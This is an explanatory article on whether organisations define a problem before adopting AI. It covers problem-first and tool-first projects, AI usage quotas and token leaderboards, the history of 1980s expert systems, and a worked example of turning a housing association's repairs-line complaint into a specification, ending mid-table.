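# Problem-first and tool-first AI projects: do organisations decide what they want solved before they adopt AI?

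## What it means to start from a problem or from a tool

In a problem-first artificial intelligence (AI) project, people state what should change and only then choose the means, which may not involve AI. In a tool-first project, people decide to use AI and then look for something to use it on. Governments, consultants and researchers often advise organisations to "start with the problem". Whether organisations follow this advice and whether it helps them are separate questions. Much of the relevant research comes from software engineering and management studies, and some of it is decades old.

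### Two first months

Suppose the head of a city licensing office wants shorter queues at the counter. She spends the first month finding out why they are long. Staff time the waits, ask visitors why they came, and learn that perhaps a third came because they had left a box empty on a form. The office could then rewrite the form, add a clerk at lunchtime or take appointments, none of which needs AI, or it could install an AI system that reads each form on arrival and flags the gaps.

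UK government guidance describes a discovery phase, typically four to eight weeks long, in which a team should build nothing (*How the discovery phase works*). A team that arrives with a solution in mind has to restate it as a problem. For example, a plan for an interactive map of contact centres becomes a question about how people can find the nearest one when they need an appointment. The team works out what the problem costs now and which constraints it cannot change (an act of parliament, for example, but not a call centre's habits). It also looks at remedies that need no new service, such as better web pages or better information for front-desk advisers, and considers how to measure success. The team may stop after discovery, and a well-founded decision to do so counts as saving money.

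Now suppose that the city's leaders haven't heard about the queues and send a memo telling every department to use AI. The office spends the first month getting licences for a tool, sending staff on a course, asking each team for ideas and reporting how many people have logged in. The queues may never come up. Or a clerk trying out the tool may notice that it spots empty boxes on forms, and the office may end up with the same form-reading system.

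Something close to the memo version happened at a large medical-device company in China, which *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 staff outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. In the first month 14.8% of them tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month or face a warning and, for repeat offences, a fine of 200 yuan. After the order, 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April and another 9.1% in May. Few users went far beyond the quota, with 12% sending exactly 200 queries and 95% sending no more than 220. Of the queries, 31% either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

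In July head office lowered the quota to 100. Branches adopted the change at different times, which allowed Gong and colleagues to compare them. Staff under the lower quota sent about 30% fewer queries, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. Sales staff sold 7% more a month. This is good evidence about quotas but none about starting from a problem or from a tool, because every branch belonged to a company that had already picked its tool.

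### The basic terms

A *problem* is a gap between how things are and how someone wants them to be. The Rotman School of Management in Toronto likewise says a problem statement should set out the gap between the current state and the goal state. Different people can have different problems, such as a long queue for visitors or an idle clerk for the treasurer. People also mistake solutions for problems. Digital NSW's *Define the problem*, guidance from the New South Wales government, gives the example of an app that shows where to buy cheap fuel. The underlying problem is that drivers spend more time and money looking for cheap fuel than they save by finding it.

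An *objective* is the result someone wants, stated so that people can tell whether they have reached it. An example is "by June, nine in ten visitors leave within twenty minutes", rather than "better service".

A *requirement* is a condition that a system must meet to serve the objective. The standard definition, in *Software Requirements* from the international engineering society IEEE, covers whatever a user needs to solve a problem or achieve an objective, along with whatever a contract or standard imposes. Some requirements are much more specific than others. The software engineer Pete Sawyer contrasts a requirement that software raise a call centre's throughput by 20% with a requirement that a task return its result within 10 milliseconds. The 20% figure is close to an objective, and engineers have to break it into specific capabilities before they can build anything. The 10-millisecond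 limit directly affects how they write the code. *Requirements engineering* is the practice of finding out, writing down and checking such conditions before and during building. If a model learns from data, someone must also choose its *target variable*, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. This quantity is often a substitute for what the organisation cares about. For example, the licensing office might train a model to predict which forms clerks will send back, although it cares about which people will have to make a second trip.

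A *use case* is a particular task in a particular setting that people use AI for. Checking renewal forms for empty boxes before the applicant leaves home is a use case, but "customer service" is too broad to be one. The *baseline* is how well people do the work now, or how well they would do it with the best option that doesn't involve AI. At MedTech Corp, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes with the assistant, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. Manual search is a fairly weak baseline here, since the company might have bought a decent search engine instead. A *pilot* is a limited trial of a system before a decision on wider use.

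The *developer* builds an AI system and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The EU's AI Act defines similar roles, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. A deployer is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. For the developer's side, the Act uses the term "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. One organisation can be both. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A deployer that buys a finished product therefore gets a system whose purpose the provider has already set, and that purpose may or may not match any gap in the deployer's own work.

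### What is wrong, and what result is wanted

The advice to start with the problem hides a choice between asking what is wrong and asking what result is wanted. A full description of the gap between the current situation and the desired one covers both, so "problem" and "objective" can seem to mean the same thing. But managers in a hurry tend to start with one question or the other.

*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) distinguishes these starting points in 356 decisions by American and Canadian organisations, sorted by how managers set a direction. Some managers began with a ready-made idea, much as a tool-first AI project does. An air-conditioning manufacturer took up another company's proposal for a solar heat pump and spent eight years failing to make one of its parts, a heat wheel, without ever looking for another way to heat and cool a house cheaply. Some began with a problem. Officials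 in Ohio who faced a growing backlog of benefit appeals studied how staff handled them and decided to process similar claims in batches. But the claims were multiplying because of a loophole in the legislation, which the director came across only when a claim already took a year. The licensing office would make the same mistake if it trained its clerks to work faster and left the form alone. Some began with an objective. A hospital's chief executive, under pressure from an insurer, set a target for cutting costs and left the heads of department to work out how to reach it. A few began by showing that respected organisations of the same kind performed better, which amounts to starting from a baseline.

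Nutt found that decisions which began with an objective lasted better than those which began with a problem. He attributes this more to how people react than to logic. Subordinates who are told of a problem suspect that blame will follow and put their effort into protecting themselves, whereas those who are given a desired result can look anywhere for a way to achieve it. The finding is awkward for the advice to start with the problem if "problem" means what is wrong, but supports it if "problem" means what should change. A problem-first project can begin with either question, because both come before the choice of means, so anyone who cites research in favour of starting with the problem needs to check which meaning the researchers had in mind.

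### Technology push and demand pull

The contrast between problem-first and tool-first projects resembles an older debate about whether innovations come from *technology push*, where science produces a technology that then finds applications, or *demand pull*, where users' wants prompt invention. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, reviewed eight well-known studies and found that they conflicted, largely because the researchers had defined their terms differently and worked at different levels. Studies of firms and projects tended to favour pull; in one, market factors were the main prompt for 45% of successful innovations and a technical opportunity for 21%. Longer histories could favour push, as with high-fructose corn syrup, a very profitable sweetener that came out of medical research on cell metabolism. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979),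 in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that the pull studies had confused human wants, which are endless, with market demand, which is evident only when a firm's demand curve shifts. Members of one research team disagreed about where an innovation had come from even when they had the same facts. The parallel with AI adoption is loose, because push and pull concern the origin of inventions and an organisation adopting AI usually meets a tool that already exists. But it is similarly hard to establish whether an AI project began with a problem or a tool.

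### Three questions in one slogan

People who say "start with the problem" may be answering whether deployers start there, whether they should, or whether projects that start there turn out better. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from November 2026 that some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) or to log a set amount of time on AI platforms. A few months earlier, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that employers were changing such incentives as the costs became a problem. Newman-Griffis (2024) writes in *AI Thinking* that pressure to stay ahead of the technology often drives adoption, a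 milder version of the complaint that AI is a solution looking for a problem. These sources do not show what proportion of projects start from a tool, because reporters pick striking cases and a project that began with an ordinary problem, such as a queue, rarely makes the news.

Advice to organisations deploying AI fairly uniformly favours starting from the problem. *AI Strategy* (2026), a guide to choosing among AI projects, recommends that business needs, rather than the technology's abilities, drive the list of candidates, although it also recommends that people who know those abilities help draw up the list. Newman-Griffis says AI use should be "goal-driven", partly because people who break a goal into steps and decide which steps AI should touch are better placed to show that the process meets professional standards or complies with the law. An office that spends public money could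 accept that reason even if problem-first projects succeeded no more often than others.

To learn whether the starting point changes results, we would need to compare projects that are otherwise alike, and these are hard to find. Chidamber and Kon complain that studies contrasting successful innovations with failures come close to tautology when they find that attention to users' needs makes the difference, since a company that ignored its users could hardly have succeeded. Project SAPPHO, a 1970s study that paired successes with failures, also linked failure to the neglect of elementary good management. Careful managers may therefore both write down a problem and get the project finished, and writing it down may contribute nothing. Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because people who know how a project ended tend to remember its beginning accordingly. A team whose system saved money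 can easily come to believe that it set out to solve a particular problem, even if it didn't.

### The order of decisions

Few projects start purely from a problem or purely from a tool. The Open University's *Third-generation innovation* presents technology push and market pull as extreme and untypical examples of a more general interaction. Ivey Business School's *Visualizing the Problem* describes problems and solutions developing together, as people frame a problem, explore an answer and then reframe the problem. Product teams have a practical reason to mix the two approaches. According to earlier research summarised in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), designers who start from a technology can count on a feasible product but may struggle to think of one that suits users, while those who start from users sometimes propose things that nobody can build,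 or pick problems that do not need AI.

The order of four decisions is a more useful guide to how a mixed project began than people's later accounts, because the decisions often leave dated traces in memos, contracts and budgets. They are when the organisation committed itself to AI (the tool), when it picked the task (the use), when it stated the result it wanted (the objective), and when it settled how to tell whether it had achieved that result (the measure). In a problem-first project, the objective comes early and the tool late, and the measure comes before the tool so that there is a baseline to compare with. In a tool-first project, the tool comes first and the use next, and the objective and the measure follow if they come at all. A quick way to check the paperwork is to ask what finding would have led the organisation to do without AI. The head of the office with the queues can name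 several such findings, but the office with the memo cannot name one.

MedTech Corp introduced the tool on 1 March for a broad use, searching the company's own information. On 31 March it introduced a measure, the number of queries. Gong and colleagues report no objective in between, such as quicker preparation for sales visits. Head office later halved the quota because branches had passed on complaints that 200 queries took too long, and it did not look at what people were asking.

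A project is tool-first if its objective already includes the tool. *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026) describes how engineers who write embedded software, which runs inside devices, picture their company's future. The overall goal on their roadmap is to become an AI-first organisation. The step before that is to redesign one or a few processes for AI agents, and metrics for validation come before the first redesign. Although the plan starts from a goal and sets metrics early, as a problem-first project would, it is tool-first because no finding along the way could lead the company to choose something other than AI.

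The energy company that Sami, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* is harder to classify. Its managers were interested in generative AI but had no particular project in mind, so they took in two AI researchers for six weeks in the spring of 2025. The researchers held 16 group interviews across nine parts of the business, asking first about daily difficulties and slow tasks, and then about openings for AI. They produced 41 use cases, a ranking and two demonstrations. Which use cases the company could pursue depended a good deal on the state of its data. Within the six weeks, the approach did start from the organisation's problems, as Sami and colleagues say. But the managers had settled on AI before anyone asked about the work, and one interview question was which challenges should have priority for "AI-driven solutions", which left little room for solutions without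 AI, such as a better form. The project was therefore tool-first overall, although it looked for problems before choosing specific uses, and this may well have been a sensible order.

The order can also change partway through. A tool-first project becomes problem-first if the team takes its ready-made solution into a discovery phase and is willing to drop it, but not if the team only rewrites the memo as a problem statement and keeps AI as the only permitted answer. A small project may leave no memo or contract behind, and then the order of decisions has to be reconstructed from the memories of people who already know how the project ended.

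## Why organisations adopt AI before choosing a problem

Critics of tool-first projects often say that AI is a solution looking for a problem. Two well-known commentators published versions of this criticism within ten days of each other in November 2026, but they disagree about what organisations should do instead.

Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, lists signs of weak demand for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks as well as generating text. In the week of Halloween, customers used an agent to order 500 deliveries and four rides from Uber, out of 320 million trips and deliveries. Commonwealth Bank in Australia gave up a plan to cut 45 customer-service jobs after its agents led to a surge in calls. The research firm Gartner has found that agents work best on very specific tasks, such as matching invoices with purchase orders, but Olson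 asks whether cheaper, traditional software could do any task that follows clear rules. If it could, agents would be unnecessary for narrow tasks and still unreliable on broad ones. She also attributes the weak demand to the technology's generality, which leaves buyers unsure where to use it.

Her best argument is the one about narrow tasks, though it does not cover every case. The rule for paying an invoice may be simple, but the invoices may arrive in hundreds of layouts, which ordinary software reads badly. The Uber figures fit her charge well, because people who want a ride can already open an app. The bank fits it less well, because it knew it wanted fewer staff and its agents failed to deliver that.

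In *Why Almost Every Corporate AI Transformation Fails* (2026), Kai-Fu Lee argues that companies aim the most capable technology ever built at their least important problems. He thinks they have problems in mind, but the wrong ones. His book *AI Native* (2026) is a guide to restructuring whole companies around AI agents under a strong mandate from the chief executive, which is itself a tool-first plan. Olson, by contrast, thinks the industry aims too high, and expects the winning products to take over narrow drudgery. Managers need not be foolish for either complaint to be true, because a sensible organisation can end up with the tool first in several ordinary ways.

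### Solutions that wait for problems

In the classic account, *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied organisations whose members have unclear goals, only partly understand how their own work gets done, and drift in and out of decisions. Universities were their main case, but they thought every organisation is like this some of the time. In such organisations, problems, solutions, participants and "choice opportunities" flow more or less independently. A choice opportunity is an occasion when the organisation has to decide something, such as a contract renewal. It is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution is somebody's product, and it often exists before the problem. Their example is a computer, which they call "an answer actively looking for a question".

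Suppose the licensing office has its annual budget meeting. The deputy head has just seen a demonstration of a form-reading system and proposes buying it. Nobody mentions the queues, because everyone who cares about them is in another meeting, arguing over lunchtime staffing. The office buys the system because it has a decision to make and a product available, and nobody checks whether the system will shorten the queues.

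Cohen and colleagues simulated this process on a computer, with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems. People can make a choice only once they have put in enough effort to solve all the problems attached to it. A choice with no problems attached therefore goes through almost at once, which is known as a decision by *oversight*. A choice with many problems attached stalls until the problems move elsewhere, and then goes through without solving them, which is known as a decision by *flight*. Across 324 variations of the simulation, the organisations made nine of their ten choices on average but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Even when they had three times the effort needed to solve everything, they made 45% of their choices by oversight or flight.

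These figures do not show that solutions come before problems. The written theory matches particular solutions with particular problems, but the simulation reduces solutions to a single number, the share of people's effort that takes effect. It therefore cannot represent a solution, such as a computer, that is available before anyone has a problem for it. It does show how an organisation can make many decisions while solving few problems. The claim that solutions wait for problems rests on the paper's observations of real organisations, mostly universities.

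### Fear, orders, sales and budgets

Fear of falling behind usually starts with a rival's announcement. Organisations that are unsure what to do tend to copy those they regard as successful, as the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. This is close to an admission of tool-first adoption, although the question was about "some technologies", not every AI project. In the same survey, 65% said they chose AI use cases by their return on investment. A company could do both by committing to AI out of fear and then ranking the possible uses. IBM sells AI, so it may benefit from reports that other companies are rushing to invest.

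Imitation goes wrong because organisations can see what a rival bought but often can't see why. A bank that copies a rival's chatbot may not have the backlog of calls that led the rival to buy it.

Orders to use AI often begin when a board or investors ask the chief executive what the company is doing about it. The chief executive tells the departments to use AI, and they have to guess why. In *IT leaders need to stop ‘pushing AI for the sake of AI’* (Kelly, 2026), an executive at the software company Appian says that many senior executives and staff "have been told to 'do AI'". *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees. It found that 42% said regular use of AI saved them about a working day a week, but 66% had received little or no guidance on what to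 do with the time. David Martin of BCG blames leaders who struggle to explain what the AI is for, and says that many companies just gave it to everyone. If the employees judged their savings correctly, the AI was useful, but many of their companies had not decided what they wanted from the saved time.

A chief executive can demand shorter queues as easily as more AI. Lee would hold the AI programme accountable for its effect on profit and loss. Profit is a very broad objective, but a company can tell whether it has met it.

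AI adoption can start with a vendor at a contract renewal. Howell, in *Why AI Progress Will Not Fail From Tech But From Human Readiness*, describes sellers pushing AI versions of software that companies already own, and executives buying quickly because they are afraid of being late. The idea for how to use AI then comes from the seller, who has little reason to compare its product with a free alternative, such as a better form. Olson thinks that some customers have needlessly replaced old automation with expensive new technology in this way. Sellers also influence how much AI use people consider normal. Weeks reports in *Inside tokenmaxxing* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use $250,000 worth of tokens. AI companies process many of those tokens on Nvidia's chips. Sellers can also warn against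 AI, as Appian did.

A budget reserved for AI has a less visible influence. Finance staff set the money aside at the start of the year, and managers soon learn to describe their problems as AI problems to get it. The licensing office could use such a fund to pay for a form-reading system but not for a redesigned form. The fund may still be sensible if older projects would otherwise take all the money. Its limits can also control the wrong thing. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped each employee's spending on tokens at $1,500 a month. The cap controls how much employees use AI, but managers still have to find out what they use it for.

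### Targets that count use

Once a company has paid for AI, its executives want to know whether anyone uses it. Because use is easier to measure than usefulness, they count tokens, logins or queries, as MedTech Corp did. Several American technology companies did the same in 2026. Amazon ranked staff by their use of AI, and some employees ran its internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their rank, according to Financial Times reporting that Roytburg (2026) summarises in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. The company had told staff the ranking would not affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching it anyway. Roytburg connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

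In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes a Microsoft engineer who asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation and had it prototype features the engineer never intended to work on. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend, recently $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. A Meta employee built a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 colleagues, who together used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta took it down after the press reported on it. One Meta engineer suspected that the company had wanted the extra use all along, to get training data for its next coding model. If so, Meta had an objective that the staff doing the work did not know about.

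Rogelberg says that companies created these incentives to encourage workers to discover use cases. That search failed partly because a token count doesn't distinguish a discovery from a waste of time. Shopify, the e-commerce company, built a similar leaderboard in 2025 and seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are doing. He found cost per token more informative than total spending, because people with expensive tokens tended to be doing deeper work. The company also renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. This is one manager's account of his own scheme, and the stories of waste come from a handful of engineers, so they don't show what share of the use was worthwhile.

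### Solutionism

A team that chooses a tool before a problem may distort the problem to fit the tool. The writer Evgeny Morozov called this habit *solutionism* in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). Solutionists recast a complicated social situation as a tidy problem with a computable answer. One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin with a phone in its lid that photographs what people throw away and shares the pictures online to encourage them to recycle more. The gadget makes sense if the problem is careless households, but much less sense if the problem is that manufacturers use too much packaging.

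Anyone can write a problem statement to fit a tool, which weakens the advice to start with the problem. An organisation that wants a form-reading system can say that its clerks cannot spot incomplete forms quickly enough, even if the forms are incomplete because people cannot understand question seven, which an editor could fix. Morozov's idea helps with this weakness, but it is hard to apply as a test because every project has to simplify its problem somehow, and a critic can call any simplification solutionist.

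In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst and colleagues (2019) describe five traps for researchers who try to make machine-learning systems fair. The last, the *solutionism trap*, is a failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. They argue that people who start with the technology and work outwards never ask whether to build it. One reason they give for not building a model is that it fixes one answer in place when people disagree about what counts as fair or change their minds about it. It is fairly easy to check whether a team fell into the solutionism trap by finding out whether it compared its system with an option that did not involve AI.

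### Expert systems in the 1980s

Companies had a similar rush of enthusiasm for AI in the 1980s, over expert systems, and we now know how it ended. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, usually through hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers write by interviewing and watching the specialist. The sales talk resembled today's, with the consultancy Butler Cox (1987) aiming to alert senior managers to the "threats and opportunities" of expert systems and to prescribe what they should do now.

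The showpiece was XCON, which checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VAX computers and worked out which parts were missing and how everything fitted together. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, DEC started the project with Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. The first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules, and turning it into a product with about 3,500 took more than 50 further person-years. The system came to configure over 97% of orders for one VAX line. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, partly because conventional programs were so hard to change, so DEC knew what it wanted solved well before it adopted an expert system. It still nearly cancelled the project three times, because the word "expert" had led people to expect a system that made no mistakes.

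Bobrow and colleagues drew on XCON and two other projects to give advice on choosing applications. The problem should be worth solving, and one sign of this is that managers will commit people and money to it. The team should look for solutions that don't use AI. It needs a good set of test cases and an expert who does the task routinely and has a stake in the result. The task should take that expert an hour or two, because simpler technology can probably handle a task that takes a few minutes, and one that takes many hours probably requires too much knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues also warn against tasks that rely mostly on common sense, which they call a "tar pit".

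Their example of a solution without AI comes from Xerox, where people were building an expert system to help technicians diagnose faults in a computer disk unit. These faults took up 30–50% of the repair group's resources, so the problem was real and expensive. During a three-month break in the project, a new disk with a single, easily replaced circuit board took the old one's place, and the expert system was no longer needed.

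This advice is tool-first in that it is for people who already want an expert system, but they are told to screen each candidate by looking at the problem. Bobrow and colleagues also correct a naive version of problem-first thinking. They say that identifying a need "does not suffice", and give the example of wanting an expert who can make money on the stock market. Their tests are split evenly between whether the problem matters and whether an expert system can solve it.

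Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, later traced by telephone an important group of systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, and about a third were still thriving. The share was probably lower among all the expert systems that companies started, because companies had already thought the catalogued ones worth listing. Forecasters had put the market for the technology at $4 billion, but it proved to be about a tenth of that.

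His explanation does not fully support either side. Most of the systems that disappeared had met their technical and economic objectives. They disappeared because users did not accept them, companies could not keep the developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. This seems to count against the problem-first reading, because a project that met its economic objective presumably had one. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a similar case in product packaging, where the group went back to its old way of working even though the benefits were clear.

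Two of these causes may go back to the start of the project. Users have little reason to accept a system that solves a problem only their manager has, and priorities shift more easily away from a problem that never mattered much. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) lists understanding the task among the issues Gill highlighted. It also summarises a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, in which the importance of the problem helped explain success but managers' support did not. This is better evidence for starting with the problem than anything in Gill, although most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer.

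A system can also fall out of use without having failed. Nokia staff used a program that configured telephone exchanges for several hundred deliveries, and the company stopped using it when its fixed-exchange business shrank. A problem-first system should be retired when the problem it was built for goes away. Gill did not sort the systems he studied by how they began, so his results cannot show that problem-first projects lasted longer. They give little support to the advice to start with a problem if that means only writing one down, but rather more if it includes finding out whose problem it is and who will look after the system once its developers have left.

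### Adopting early in order to learn

The best reply to the critics is that people often cannot say what they would use a tool for until they have used it. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an organisation with unclear goals "discovers preferences through action", and that people often do not know the question until they know the answer. They do not think the garbage-can process solves problems well, but it allows an organisation to act when nobody agrees on the objective.

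Supporters of AI mandates also argue that employees need prompting to change their habits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's ranking unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Conaway (2026) explains in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that advocates of leaderboards see them as a necessary push, partly because many software developers distrust AI's output and resist using it regularly. Even Howell, who warns against buying in a hurry, says the most valuable opportunities often appear once people experiment in their daily work.

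Adopting AI early without a defined use can therefore be rational as a cheap experiment, in which the organisation spends a little now to make a better decision about spending a lot later. This works only if the trial is cheap enough to abandon, someone reviews what people tried, and the findings can change the next decision. Thawar's conversations at Shopify meet the second condition, but a quota of queries does not, because it rewards use even when nobody learns from it. A more disciplined version is to search the organisation's tasks for places where a known AI ability would help.

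Organisations also have reasons to wait. They can learn from other people's mistakes and run the same trial for less, as Rogelberg reports that the price of tokens has fallen by 90% since 2023. But they will learn little about their own work by waiting, and that knowledge keeps its value when the tools change. In the 1980s, the oil-services company Schlumberger built an expert system to interpret borehole measurements. A member of the project told Bobrow and colleagues that one of its most useful products was a document setting out the experts' rules and the reasons for them, which people could read without the software.

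Some early projects also found a better problem after they had started. Nokia's planning tool began as an attempt to automate planning and tracking projects, and its developers later turned to showing the plans on screen. Users mostly ignored the automatic scheduler and moved tasks by hand, because that gave them more freedom. The tool later became a separate company's product. It is one of eight systems that Nurminen and colleagues had helped to build and chose to write about because they were influential and widely used. The example therefore shows that a project can find its problem late, but not how often this happens.

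## How a problem becomes a specification for an AI system

A team can't build a system from a complaint such as "tenants can't get through to the repairs line". To turn it into a specification, the team works out who is affected, the causes, the objective, the baseline, the options, the requirements, the measure of success and a rule for stopping. Published methods divide this work differently, and teams go back and forth between the steps, but they are easiest to explain in order.

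Suppose a housing association's repairs line takes 1,000 calls a week. Each lasts 8 minutes on average, so staff spend about 133 hours a week on the phone.

### From the complaint to its causes

The *complaint* is what somebody said before anyone analysed it. A tenant tells the board that she waited forty minutes to report a dripping tap. The team should record who complained, what happened and how often, without proposing a remedy, but people often include one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Framing Data Science Problems the Right Way From the Start* gives the example of a bank that is losing market share in consumer loans, whose leaders think competitors have better models. Stating the problem as "build more sophisticated loan risk models" rules out hiring more loan officers, training them better or improving the marketing.

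Next the team lists the *affected people*, meaning everyone who handles the complaint or suffers from its causes, and notes what each of them wants and who has the power to decide. Here these are the tenants, the call handlers, the plumbers and the contractor who employs the plumbers. Teams tend to ask whoever is easiest to reach, but tenants who stopped ringing long ago don't appear in this week's call records, and they may be the worst off. The MIT Sloan article also recommends involving the people who will supply the data and run the finished system, because those who dispute the definition of a problem may later try to make the project fail.

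To find the *causes*, the team needs to study the call records, listen to calls and spend a day with the plumbers. It should then explain the gap, with a number on each part where possible. Of the 1,000 callers, 450 already have a repair on order and only want to know how it is going. If their calls are of average length, they take up 60 of the 133 hours. Many teams would stop at this cause, but the callers may be asking because nobody gave them a date, because the contractor keeps changing it, or because the plumber is three weeks late, and each of these needs a different remedy. A team that doesn't yet know which is true can say so and run a small investigation. It should also ask tactfully, since Nutt found that staff who hear the word "problem" tend to expect blame.

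### The objective decides the answer

Someone with authority then uses the findings about causes to choose the *objective*. The director might want staff to spend fewer hours on calls, tenants to know when a plumber is coming, or taps to be mended sooner. The call records don't determine which of these she should choose. The objective should include a quantity and a date, such as "by September, staff spend no more than 95 hours a week on calls". Even an objective this precise may omit what must not get worse. The association could meet this one by leaving the phone to ring, just as the bank could win back market share by lending to people who won't repay. The director therefore adds a condition that no more tenants give up waiting on the phone than do now.

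The *baseline* comes from records of the current work, which the team should collect before anything changes. Here it consists of the 133 hours, the 450 progress calls and the number of callers who hang up. A team that measures only one week may pick one when frozen pipes raise the workload, and almost any system introduced afterwards will seem to help.

In the *options* step, the team uses the causes, the objective and the baseline to compare possible solutions in the same units. One option is to text tenants when the association books their repair, when the date changes and when the plumber sets off. If the texts prevent 300 progress calls a week, they save 300 × 8 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. Another option is a chatbot that settles 250 calls a week. Staff spend 2 minutes checking each conversation, so the chatbot saves 6 minutes a call, or 25 hours a week. It would have to settle 400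 calls a week to match the texts. Even if nobody checked its answers, settling 250 calls would save only about 33 hours.

The texts would cut the total to about 93 hours, which meets the objective, but the chatbot would cut it only to 108, which is still too high. The association can't expect to save 65 hours by using both, because many of the calls the chatbot would settle are progress calls that the texts would already have prevented.

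Neither the chatbot nor the texts would get a tap mended sooner. If the director wants faster repairs, the team should look at how the contractor stocks parts and plans routes. AI might still help there, perhaps with a model that predicts from the tenant's description which part the plumber should bring. If she wants tenants to be able to report a leak at three in the morning, the texts won't help, and the team should compare the chatbot with a night-time answering service. Teams go wrong at this step when they compare an AI system only with doing nothing. By that comparison, saving 25 hours a week looks like a good reason to buy a chatbot, even though the texts would save 40.

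### Requirements, measure and stopping rule

*Requirements* turn the chosen option into checkable conditions. The texts must give the date in the contractor's diary and go out within ten minutes of a change. A chatbot would need more, such as passing any message that mentions gas or exposed wiring to a person at once. When a system learns from data, teams tend to specify the model's accuracy and little else. In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) list 59 concerns, grouped under the system's objectives, users' experience, infrastructure, model and data. They warn that incomplete specifications leave most decisions to data scientists. A survey of 188 practitioners found that data scientists often end up handling the requirements too.

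The team derives the *measure of success* from the objective and the baseline, and should settle the figure, its source, the date and who will read it. For the repairs line, the figure is weekly staff hours on calls, including time spent checking and on repeat calls. Counting what the new tool already records, such as texts sent or chats closed, is tempting but can mislead, because a closed chat may mean that the tenant got an answer or that she gave up.

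Finally, the team needs a *rule for stopping*, which depends on the measure and on how much the organisation is willing to lose. The association might decide to drop the texts if, after two months, they are preventing fewer than 150 calls a week. It should write this down before it starts, while nobody has a reputation at stake in the result. Without such a rule, organisations tend to extend a disappointing trial. The same can happen if the rule covers only technical faults, because a chatbot can work without faults and still not save any time.

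### CRISP-DM and the missing step

The most widely used published method for getting from a business aim to a data project is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), which dates from around 2000. It has six phases, and teams may return to earlier ones: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In the business understanding phase, teams first establish what the organisation wants and then convert it into what the guide calls "a data mining problem definition". For the repairs line, this might mean getting from "fewer hours on the phone" to "predict which repairs will lead to a progress call". *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) calls this conversion "underspecified in the extreme" and adds that practitioners often describe it as an art.

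*From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026), by Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, reviewed peer-reviewed methods for turning a business need into a machine-learning specification. The review narrowed 129 articles to 18 methods, including CRISP-DM, and rated each on seven stages, from framing the problem to planning deployment. Five methods gave strong guidance on framing the problem and five on specifying the data. Only two gave strong guidance on turning goals into questions that a system could answer, and none did on choosing the machine-learning task. Fifteen of the 18 list a task or an algorithm among their outputs, so most methods require this choice without strong guidance on how to make it.

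Four methods partly help with choosing the task. GR4ML breaks goals into questions but has no rules for turning a question into a task. A method for developing AI use cases matches problems to broad abilities such as "prediction". BDDS, a process for business problems, looks for root causes and reserves AI for cases where people have plenty of data but don't understand how the parts of a situation depend on one another. SmartML picks an algorithm automatically, but only after somebody has decided that the task is classification.

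The ratings involve judgement, and one researcher made most of them, although a colleague who independently rated six of the methods largely agreed. The review doesn't include companies' unpublished methods. It also can't show whether detailed rules would help, since the step may depend on knowledge of a particular organisation that no general method can contain.

Trabelsi and colleagues sketch what such rules might look like. The type of question suggests the task, as in these examples from the repairs line:

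| Question | Machine-learning task |
|---|---|
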